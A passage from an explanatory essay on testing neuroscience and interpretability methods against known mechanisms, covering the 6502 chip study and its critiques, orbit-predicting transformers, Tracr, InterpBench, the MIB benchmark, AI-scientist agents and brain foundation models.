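The zebrafish search could use only existing recordings. A 2026 pilot study, *Can AI Scientists Discover Neural Mechanisms?*, let AI agents choose their own experiments on a whole-brain model of the fruit fly. In each of the six tasks, an agent sees simplified recordings of neurons and behaviour, forms a hypothesis, intervenes, and revises the hypothesis until its experimental budget runs out. It must then explain the mechanism and predict the result of an intervention it hasn't tried.

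The main score, Node F1, rates the agent's list of the neurons involved. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that names half of the right neurons and no wrong ones has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The study reports average scores for the feeding and grooming tasks.

| Agent | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 6 | Budget 8 |
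|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans its experiments | 0.856 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Remembers results but doesn't plan | 0.789 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| No memory | 0.578 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A language model that answered in one step, without this cycle of experiments, scored 0.532 with the neurons' names hidden and 1.000 with the real names, presumably because it had learned about these neurons from published research. The planning agent scored 1.000 either way. Without the anonymised version, the agent's perfect score could have come from knowing the literature alone. The same problem would arise if someone asked a language model to explain the 6502, whose workings are described in many textbooks.

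The perfect scores show that an agent can find the right neurons in these two tasks, but they are little evidence of how agents would do on harder ones. Node F1 also measures only whether an agent finds the neurons that matter, not whether it works out what they do. The study describes its results as a check that the benchmark can distinguish between agents, not as a definitive ranking.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

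Researchers increasingly train large networks on neural recordings, hoping that a network that can predict the activity will have captured something about how it arises. An example from physics shows what can go wrong. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

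The simulation followed Newton's law, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To see whether the transformer had learned anything like this, the team trained it further on examples of the force and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then used software to search for a formula that fit the transformer's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. The software found a different nonsensical law for each sample, including one that made the force proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

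That comparison was somewhat uneven. A planet much lighter than its sun follows the same path whatever its mass. A network given only positions can therefore learn little about the planet's mass, which it needs to calculate the force. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which can be worked out from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they trained the networks further to reconstruct the board from the list of moves, the reconstructions were often wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The networks had learned enough about the board for their original task.

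The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* applies the orbit result to brains. It suggests that a transformer trained on recordings from the motor cortex might predict firing rates very well without showing what the circuit computes.

Later work shows that the failure depended on how the researchers set up the network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the original transformer and found that it represented space only roughly. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Without accurate distances, it could hardly calculate a force. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so that small prediction errors would not build up.

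These networks predicted orbits well, but what they represented depended on how many past positions they could see. For short time steps, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The planet's acceleration depends only on its current position, so two positions are enough to predict the next one. A network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration. A network given 100 can instead fit an ellipse, the shape Johannes Kepler used to describe orbits before Newton explained them, and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for quantities related to the acceleration and to the ellipse.

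| | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network that saw 100 positions made the better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have selected the less accurate representation of the force.

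Liu and colleagues did not change the force signal to check that the networks use it. In each network, even the less favoured account reached an R² of about 0.9, which would look convincing if nobody had tested the alternative. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler problem than Vafa and colleagues did, with a single planet and a fixed sun. The contrast between the networks still makes it likely that the amount of visible history affected how they made their predictions.

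### Compiling a program into a network

Researchers can usually only guess at the mechanism of a trained network, but they can also build a network whose mechanism they have chosen. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training.

One program compiled with Tracr calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. It first marks each letter 1 if it is an x and 0 if not, then averages the marks up to each position. For the letters x, a, c, x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr turns the first step into an ordinary layer and the second into an attention head, and it stores each variable in a separate part of the network's activity. Anyone who analyses the network can compare their explanation with the program.

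Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have weights and activity values that are mostly zero, and each variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression step that represented the activity in fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14.

A network that sorts numbers still did so almost perfectly after compression, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the originals was only about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The compiled network had represented each number's place in the sorted list with a separate on-off signal for every possible place. The compressed one seems to have used a single quantity instead. The training had changed part of the mechanism, so the original program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

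### Training a network to contain a circuit

The 86 transformers in *InterpBench* are a compromise between compiled and ordinary networks. Its developers trained each one to perform a task using a particular circuit. For 85 of them, the circuit came from a Tracr program. The other uses a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for completing a sentence about two people with the right name.

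To train a network to contain the adder, a developer could assign certain units to represent P. The developer then runs the network on the input 011 but replaces the activity of those units with their activity on 000, where P is 0. In the adder, changing P in this way changes SUM from 0 to 1 and CARRY from 1 to 0. In the variant, CARRY would stay at 1. Penalising the network whenever its outputs after the replacement differ from the adder's therefore pushes it towards the adder's mechanism and not just its behaviour.

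This is not quite enough, because units that the developer hasn't assigned to any gate may also affect the answer. *InterpBench* therefore adds a second penalty, which applies if replacing the activity of an unassigned unit makes the output wrong. Its developers trained the main 16 networks until they passed both kinds of test every time on new data.

They then tested five methods that search for circuits. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), an ablation method, replaces the signal on one connection at a time and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. Subnetwork Probing trains a mask that keeps as few components as possible while preserving the behaviour. Despite its name, it doesn't decode a variable. An edgewise version masks connections instead of components. Edge Attribution Patching uses the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes,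 to estimate the effect of replacing each signal. A refined version averages the gradients over several points between the original signal and its replacement.

The developers scored each method by the area under the ROC curve for connections. ACDC did significantly better than Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004). The effect size was 0.74, meaning that ACDC would score higher in about 74 per cent of random pairings of one result from each method. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. ACDC also did better than the edgewise version of Subnetwork Probing and the basic form of attribution patching, but its scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the refined form of attribution patching.

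Circuits worked out by hand are a less reliable standard. The developers found that, when GPT-2 small does the name task, some components outside the published circuit affect the answer more than some components inside it. A method that correctly identified those outside components would get a lower score.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare methods on ordinary language models too. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers four tasks: the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Of its five models, only one, trained in the style of *InterpBench*, has a known circuit. For the other four, the benchmark has to rely on faithfulness:

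faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything replaced) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything replaced)

The score here is how much higher the model rates the right answer than the answer for a contrasting prompt. Mueller and colleagues calculate faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. They summarise the results as the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, where higher is better, and as the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, where lower is better.

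The two measures can disagree. Suppose the full model scores 4, a model with everything replaced scores 0, and a circuit that leaves out the parts that suppress the right answer scores 6. The circuit's faithfulness is 1.5, which raises the first measure but counts as an error in the second. The second is better for explaining the whole mechanism, because suppression is part of it.

In this part of the benchmark, attribution methods and methods that train a mask did best. A separate part tests how well methods locate a particular variable in a model, using swaps like the one for the carry in 17 + 25. Distributed alignment search did best there. It uses examples of such swaps to learn which directions in the activity to exchange. Sparse autoencoders, which break activity down into features without being given a variable to find, did no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

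The first of these methods has a clear advantage because the researcher specifies which variable to find and trains the method on the kind of intervention used to score it. It is best at locating a variable that someone has already proposed. The poor result for sparse autoencoders is more informative, since ordinary neurons can be read directly from the network and a useful decomposition should outperform them.

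Newer entries have improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods helped to find circuits, as did filtering out components whose contribution to the model's behaviour was unstable. Methods that could transform the activity nonlinearly were substantially better than earlier ones at locating variables. That gain is harder to interpret, because a flexible transformation, like a powerful probe, may find a variable that the model doesn't use.

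### How planted circuits may differ from learned ones

Researchers can't be sure which algorithm a network has learned if they train it in the usual way, but a network forced to use a known algorithm may not resemble ordinary ones. *InterpBench* gives some evidence that its networks do. The weights in one of them have nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained network for the same task. When researchers disable the parts that ACDC rejects, the *InterpBench* networks also respond more like ordinary networks than compiled networks do.

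Gradients in the planted networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every test. This may be why Subnetwork Probing and basic attribution patching, which both rely on gradients, did badly. Methods of the same two general kinds did best in MIB's comparison, which was mostly on ordinary language models. That fits the explanation, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

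The other difference is the type of lesion. During training, *InterpBench* replaces a unit's activity with its activity on another input, and components outside the planted circuit have almost no effect when replaced this way. But in one network, setting the activity of the median component outside the circuit to zero changed 75 per cent of the outputs. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. The developers acknowledge that the result may also mean the planted circuit is not the network's whole mechanism.

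Planted networks are also small, and each performs a single task, whereas a language model uses the same units for many tasks. *InterpBench* did not test sparse autoencoders on them because they had too few features to separate. Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement, and *InterpBench* similarly argues that a method that fails on its networks will not give faithful results on the largest language models. The small gradients are a reason to doubt *InterpBench*'s claim, because the planting itself could cause a method to fail even if the method works on ordinary networks.

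## What low agreement does and does not show

A method that fails on a small network with a planted circuit might still work on an ordinary one, so the step from one failure to the next system needs an argument. Jonas and Kording take this step from chips to brains when they ask how anyone could expect methods that can't deal with a simple processor to work on a brain. Stated exactly, the inference is:

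1. Under good conditions, a method missed the known mechanism of one system.
2. Another system, whose mechanism nobody knows, resembles the first in the respects that affect the method.
3. So the method's results on the other system are not enough, on their own, to reveal its mechanism.

This conclusion does not rule out that much of what the methods have found in brains is correct, and other evidence may confirm it.

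### How much one failure proves

Jonas and Kording argued against a popular belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data, and that large enough datasets and advanced analysis will lead to fundamental insights. They had complete data on the chip, but standard analyses did not produce an understanding of it. This one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that complete data and standard analyses always produce understanding, whether or not the chip resembles a brain.

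The conclusion about brains is weaker because it generalises from a single chip. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much one failure should count. Someone who starts with no opinion about how often a method works on systems of a certain kind should estimate its chance of working on the next one as

(successes + 1) ÷ (tests + 2)

The estimate of a method's success rate is 1/2 before any test, 1/3 after one failure and 1/5 after three. Failure on the 6502 should therefore lower confidence in a method, but it can't show that the method usually fails. The three games don't count as three tests because they all ran on the same chip.

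The false leads matter more than the methods' failure to find the mechanism. Suppose a physiologist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain transistor helps set a pixel's brightness, then finds that it has a clean brightness curve. If 80 per cent of real brightness transistors have such curves and only 1 per cent of the others do, the probability rises to about 90 per cent. If 20 per cent of the others do, it rises only to about 31 per cent. These figures are invented. The chip study doesn't supply the real ones, but it shows that some transistors with no direct part in setting brightness have clean curves. In a brain, nobody can measure how often this happens without an independent way of finding out what the neurons do.

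### Brains differ from chips

Jonas and Kording concede that brains differ from the 6502 processor in many ways. Neural systems are analogue, work far more slowly and do far more in parallel. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. Jonas and Kording accept that people should be sceptical about generalising from one to the other, but see little reason to think that any of their methods would be more meaningful on brains. Like the processor, brains contain modules that can switch their inputs and outputs, they have rhythms that may act as clocks, and a few of their connections may matter more than the rest.

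These parallels are loose, and having no reason to expect better results is not evidence that the results would be equally bad. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, offers a reason to expect better. Engineers design each layer of a computer to hide its internal workings and connect to its neighbours through a fixed interface, so people can design games without thinking about transistors, or chips without thinking about games. Nobody can redesign part of a nervous system in this way. Development and learning adjust it gradually while it continues to work, and the essay suggests that this ties the activity of its parts more closely to the outside world.

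The essay cites neurons that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston, experiences that surgeons evoke by stimulating the brain, and memories that experimenters have selectively erased in animals. Artificial neural networks also change gradually during training, and researchers find many more interpretable units in them than in a processor. The stimulation and erasure experiments are the strongest evidence here because they are interventions. The number of interpretable units is less persuasive because an easy interpretation of a unit can still be wrong. The essay presents its explanation as a guess.

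Differences between chips and brains may explain some of the methods' failures but not others. The 6502's clock is far more exact than any brain rhythm, so the problems it causes for correlation-based methods may not occur in brains. But the false tuning to brightness probably came from the changing stages of a game, and the tasks animals perform also have changing stages. Lesions should be harder to interpret in brains than in chips. In a public question session, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), Jonas said that the biggest problem with lesions in complex organisms is how well neural systems reorganise and recover, which has no known counterpart in the microprocessor.

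A more radical objection is that the brain isn't a computer at all. The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* raises it by citing Robert Epstein, who argues that brains do not process information or store memories. If Epstein is right, the chip is a poor stand-in for a brain, but population decoding also rests on a false assumption, that neurons carry information. Another blog post, *Testing our tools* (2016), argues that because a digital processor produced data that look like brain recordings, such data can't show that brains are not classical computers. This is correct, but the data also can't show that brains are classical computers.

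### The game is in the program

Perhaps the most damaging objection is that Jonas and Kording looked for something the chip doesn't contain. A general-purpose processor has no mechanism for Donkey Kong, because the game is in the instructions on the cartridge. In December 2017, the blogger behind SelfAwarePatterns argued that their method of disabling transistors and watching a game confuses the hardware with the software that runs on it. The blogger proposed disabling parts of the 6502 and testing its general computing functions instead, and in the comments suggested adding, subtracting, storing and comparing numbers.

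The critique also explains why brains should differ from commercial processors. These processors are roughly a million times faster than nervous systems, so they can do most things in software. An engineer with only slow components would have to build common functions directly into the hardware. If evolution faced the same constraint, we should expect brains to have specialised circuits, and damage to a particular brain region does often remove a particular ability.

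One reader imagined the processor running an artificial neural network that recognises cats. Removing a neuron from a brain would then correspond to removing a unit from the simulated network. Breaking a transistor would be more like removing a gene from every neuron, because the processor simulates all the units one after another on the same hardware, and the fault could affect every one of them.

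The objection is valid against any attempt to explain Donkey Kong by pointing to transistors. But the lesion results gave no sign that this was the wrong thing to look for. They included 186 transistors whose loss stopped only one game from starting, whereas a better method would have shown that all the games shared the same general-purpose parts. The objection also doesn't explain why the other analyses failed to find the adders and registers, which are in the hardware and which all three games use.

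According to the critique, Jonas replies that the brain might have a vast software layer of its own. The blogger grants this but considers it unlikely, because lesions of the brain have much more specific effects than lesions of the 6502. But these lesions differ in scale, since neurologists usually see damage to whole regions and the chip experiment disabled single transistors. Jonas and Kording note that disabling a large part of the console, such as the entire TIA, might roughly separate functions. They add that locating a function is only the first step towards understanding it.

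Many behaviours that neuroscientists study are learned. No part of a rat's brain evolved to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. A rat that has learned to do this may use general circuits for timing and movement, in which case calling one of their cells a "lever-pressing neuron" could be as misleading as calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor".

### Uncontrolled behaviour

A good experimenter would not start with a video game, which uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would be far more meaningful if experimenters could also control exactly which code the processor was running. But they defend the games as the chip's version of natural behaviour, and add that producing a behaviour that uses only one brain function is extremely difficult, or impossible, in animals.

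The adder shows how much an experimenter can learn by controlling the inputs. Suppose the experimenter holds A and B fixed, switches C from 0 to 1, and records which gates change. P and G never change, so C doesn't influence them. The other gates respond as follows.

| A and B | H in the adder | H in the variant | SUM | CARRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | No change | No change | Changes | No change |
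| Exactly one is 1 | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Both 1 | No change | Changes | Changes | No change |

Without damaging anything, the experimenter learns which gates C influences and, from the last row, which of the two designs is in use. A similar experiment on the 6502 could compare two programs that differ in a single instruction, for example one that adds two numbers and one that combines them with AND.

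This objection weakens the first premise of the inference. The study tested the methods on ideal recordings of the chip, but during uncontrolled behaviour. Its results therefore apply most directly to studies in which animals behave freely or perform complicated tasks, and less directly to those in which a physiologist varies one feature of a stimulus at a time.

### Naive use of the methods

Jonas and Kording themselves say they tested the "naïve use" of the methods. They chose classic techniques that graduate students learn, applied each of them once, and did not use the results to design further experiments. A working neuroscientist would form a hypothesis from the brightness curves, test it, and probably find it was wrong. On this view, the study tested isolated analyses rather than the way scientists combine them.

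Jonas said in the *PLOS Science Wednesday* session that one response to the study was that it merely showed that Jonas was a bad experimentalist. Many neuroscientists agreed with the criticism of every method except their own. This could be bias, but specialists may also know best how to avoid the mistakes that are easy to make with their method.

The seriousness of the objection depends on how neuroscientists use the methods in practice. Kording claimed in the session that every experimentalist he had discussed functional connectivity with wanted to treat its results as causal, although the statisticians who develop the techniques know that they are not. That is one person's impression, but if it is roughly right, the naive reading is common and deserves testing. Kording also complained that thousands of laboratories repeat analyses such as tuning curves and Granger causality in slightly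 different settings before anyone understands what the results mean, but he did not object to the methods themselves.

Low agreement from a single round of analysis doesn't show that a longer investigation would fail. To find that out, someone would have to give the simulator to researchers who don't know how processors work and let them choose their own experiments.

### Degrees of understanding

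The SelfAwarePatterns blogger also objects that Jonas and Kording's supporters treat understanding as all or nothing. The blogger prefers to think of it as reducing uncertainty, so even an imprecise, incomplete picture is better than none.

Partial progress can be measured exactly for the adder. Its wires and three possible kinds of gate allow 243 circuits, so the initial uncertainty is 7.9 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 243. Establishing that G is an AND gate leaves 81 circuits and removes 1.6 bits, a fifth of the total. Someone who knows only that G is an AND gate does not understand the adder but has made real progress.

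Some of the results from the chip are progress of this kind, such as finding the clock and the group of transistors that store bits. Under a graded standard, the methods get credit for these results. They get none for the Donkey Kong transistors, because anyone who believed the chip had such transistors would be further from the truth than before.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* separates three meanings of understanding. The first is finding internal variables that track the surroundings or behaviour, which neuroscientists can do for both brains and language models. The second is occasionally finding reliable ways to change behaviour by altering those variables, which they can also do. The third is explaining a system as precisely as we can explain how turning a key starts an engine, which nobody can yet do for either. Jonas and Kording apply the third standard, so part of the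 disagreement is only about what "understanding" means. But the first standard is too weak to be of much use, because the transistors tuned to brightness would meet it.

### What might have worked

Jonas and Kording suggest that their analysis might have gone better with control over the code, a theory that told them to look for adders, or methods that search for hierarchical structure or combine data from several processors. They did not try any of these on the chip, and they say they can offer no definitive conclusion.

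To search for an adder, a researcher who knows that one exists would also need to understand how the chip represents numbers in binary, and to control what goes in and out of one small region, as physiologists do when they study a slice of brain tissue. The number of possible theories of the brain is enormous. Jonas and Kording think that people may eventually guess the right one if the brain is simple, but that guessing and testing might never find it if the brain isn't.

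Engineers who reverse-engineer a chip start with much of this knowledge. They know which arrangement of transistors forms a NAND gate, so they can search the netlist for it, replace each match with a symbol, and search the resulting smaller diagram for familiar arrangements of gates. Eight adders that pass carries along a chain are probably part of an arithmetic unit. The engineers can use the published list of instructions to work out which control signals to expect, and they can check their guesses with short test programs.

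Coward (2024), in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, explains how engineers can move between levels of description. At every level, a computer only carries out instructions and reads or writes data, so a statement about a large module translates into statements about its parts. Coward contrasts this approach with brain models that treat all the neurons in a group as more or less identical. Engineers make the same simplification when they calculate a computer's heat flow or electrical noise, but never when they design its features, because the features depend on exactly how each transistor is connected.

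Coward believes that a similar hierarchy exists in brains. Natural selection favours brains that use few neurons and can learn something new without disrupting what they already know, and Coward argues that these pressures lead to modules. On this theory, the brain's two general processes are detecting conditions, mainly in the cortex, and recommending behaviours, mainly in structures such as the basal ganglia. Nobody has used this theory of brain organisation to recover a known mechanism. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that brains lack the separate layers of a computer. If the layers of a brain are not separate, a method that searches for a hierarchy may find one that isn't there.

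In the question session, Jonas recommended experiments that take hours instead of weeks, so that researchers can reject wrong hypotheses sooner. Jonas also thought that wiring maps could help researchers choose between decades-old theories of the sensory and motor systems. Another of Jonas's concerns was that neuroscience too often neglects formal descriptions of what a behaviour achieves. Nearly all these remedies add knowledge that recordings alone don't provide. The simulated zebrafish result supports this approach, since the search recovered the circuit only when it had a description of the circuit's structure.

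### The argument reaches neural networks

In 2025, the chip study came up in a debate about standards of evidence in research on neural networks. Most machine learning research relies on public benchmarks. Researchers soon abandon training methods that don't improve the scores, so the field can make progress even with fast work and weak statistics. No comparable score measures whether someone has understood a network's internal workings. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's answer, attracted enthusiasm until later work showed that many of the apparent insights were unreliable. Sparse autoencoders have had a similar history. The methods used on the 6502 also gave plausible results that missed the mechanism. The argument goes that researchers should therefore ask, before publishing, how they might be fooling themselves and which test would reveal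 it.

One reply is that models with a known mechanism can supply the missing score. This was the idea behind *InterpBench*. With that score, researchers would no longer need to guard against every possible source of error and could concentrate on making the test models realistic.

Planted circuits may differ from the ones that networks learn, so a researcher who focuses only on raising a method's score could end up with a method that works only on planted circuits. Tests on known mechanisms are therefore better for exposing bad methods than for certifying good ones, and researchers still need controls and follow-up experiments.

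An explanation can help predict what a network will do, despite the more sceptical reply that nobody needs one because they can just run the network. Running it shows its behaviour only on the inputs tried, and doesn't show in advance what altering it will do. For example, forcing P to 0 spoils the carry in the adder but not in its variant.

### Five principles for inferring a mechanism

Hu and colleagues try to say what each kind of evidence can establish. They propose five principles for research on the mechanisms of neural networks, drawn largely from the history of neuroscience. They also propose a preliminary principle that every result depends partly on how the researcher measured it. For example, when researchers replace a network's activity with activity from an altered input, the result can depend on how they altered the input and how they score the effect. Jonas and Kording also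 made a measurement choice when they counted only switches from off to on as spikes.

The first of the five principles is to treat the choice of explanatory unit as a hypothesis. Researchers with a good method for studying single neurons tend to assume that single neurons are what matters. Hu and colleagues recommend checking the neighbouring levels. If one unit seems to carry a variable, researchers should check whether the rest of the population carries it too, and if a population seems to carry it, whether a few units would be enough. In the chip study, researchers treated the transistor as the natural unit when they made lesions and measured tuning curves, although a textbook explains the processor mainly in terms of gates, adders and registers.

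A system can contain information that it doesn't use. An intervention can test for use, but the chip's clock would easily pass such a test because the processor stops without it. Researchers can therefore show that a system uses a signal and still know almost nothing about the computation.

The third principle is that showing a part is causally relevant doesn't show what causal role it plays. The 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped all three games are relevant, but the lesions don't show whether a given transistor belongs to an adder, a register or the decoder. To find out, a researcher could predict where and when the effects of a disturbance should appear, and which quantities should stay the same.

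Even a correct list of roles leaves out how the parts depend on one another, which the fourth principle addresses. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a study by Li and colleagues (2016) of a region of the mouse's motor cortex. While a mouse waits to make a movement, the activity of neurons in this region on both sides of the brain predicts which movement it will make. Each side might maintain this activity independently, both might hold spare copies, or each might need the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. The best explanation is that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Neither experiment alone would have shown this, just as disabling one copy of a duplicated gate doesn't reveal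 the spare.

The last principle is to look for what stays the same when conditions change, and then to reconsider the choice of unit. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm a language model used remained fairly stable across training, tasks and model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. Separately trained sparse autoencoders may also find different features that together cover the same part of the model's activity. The adders would pass this test because all the games use them, but the Donkey Kong transistors would fail it because they depend on which game is running.

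Hu and colleagues describe these principles as questions to revisit rather than a checklist. They support the principles with well-chosen examples but do not test whether researchers who follow them recover a known mechanism more often than researchers who don't. The 6502 or a set of planted circuits would be a good subject for that test. The principles also offer limited help with finding the right hypothesis, which was the main difficulty with the adder.

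### Does predicting a brain explain it?

The same question now arises about models of the brain itself. According to *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (Mesa, 2026), several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that large neural networks trained on vast amounts of brain data will keep improving, as language models did. In 2026, Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released such models of human or mouse brains or began building them. On 11 November, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body.

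One reason for doubt is the size of these models. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* compares them with Newton's laws, which are compact enough that you can use them to explain to a child why pulling in your arms makes you spin faster on a chair. A network with a huge number of parameters may have no such short description, and could remain a very good predictor that nobody understands.

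CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* argues that the problem is the type of model. A network that reproduces recordings does not, by itself, explain how behaviour arises from the feedback loop between the brain and the body and surroundings. The laboratory would prefer models that include this loop and whose internal parts correspond to identifiable parts of the animal. Such models would be easier to check, but a model can include a body and still have the wrong mechanism for controlling it.

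In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) accepts that nobody built today's AI models to explain the brain, but proposes treating them as model organisms that researchers can disturb and modify. For example, researchers can train a language model further so that its internal activity more closely resembles brain recordings. Hu and colleagues add that a mechanism found inside such a model is a hypothesis about the brain that only separate evidence from brains can confirm.

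Jonas and Kording had a simulation that predicted the 6502's behavior perfectly, yet their analyses of its output recovered little of the chip's mechanism. Accurate prediction is therefore not an explanation by itself. The lesion experiment would have been impractical on a real chip, though, and the simulation made it possible. A good model of a brain could be just as useful for experiments.

The chip's simulation responds correctly to damage because James and colleagues built it from the real wiring, but a network trained only to predict recordings may respond incorrectly, as the zebrafish models built without structural information showed. Before relying on experiments in a brain model, researchers need to check that it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on real brains, including kinds of intervention absent from its training data.
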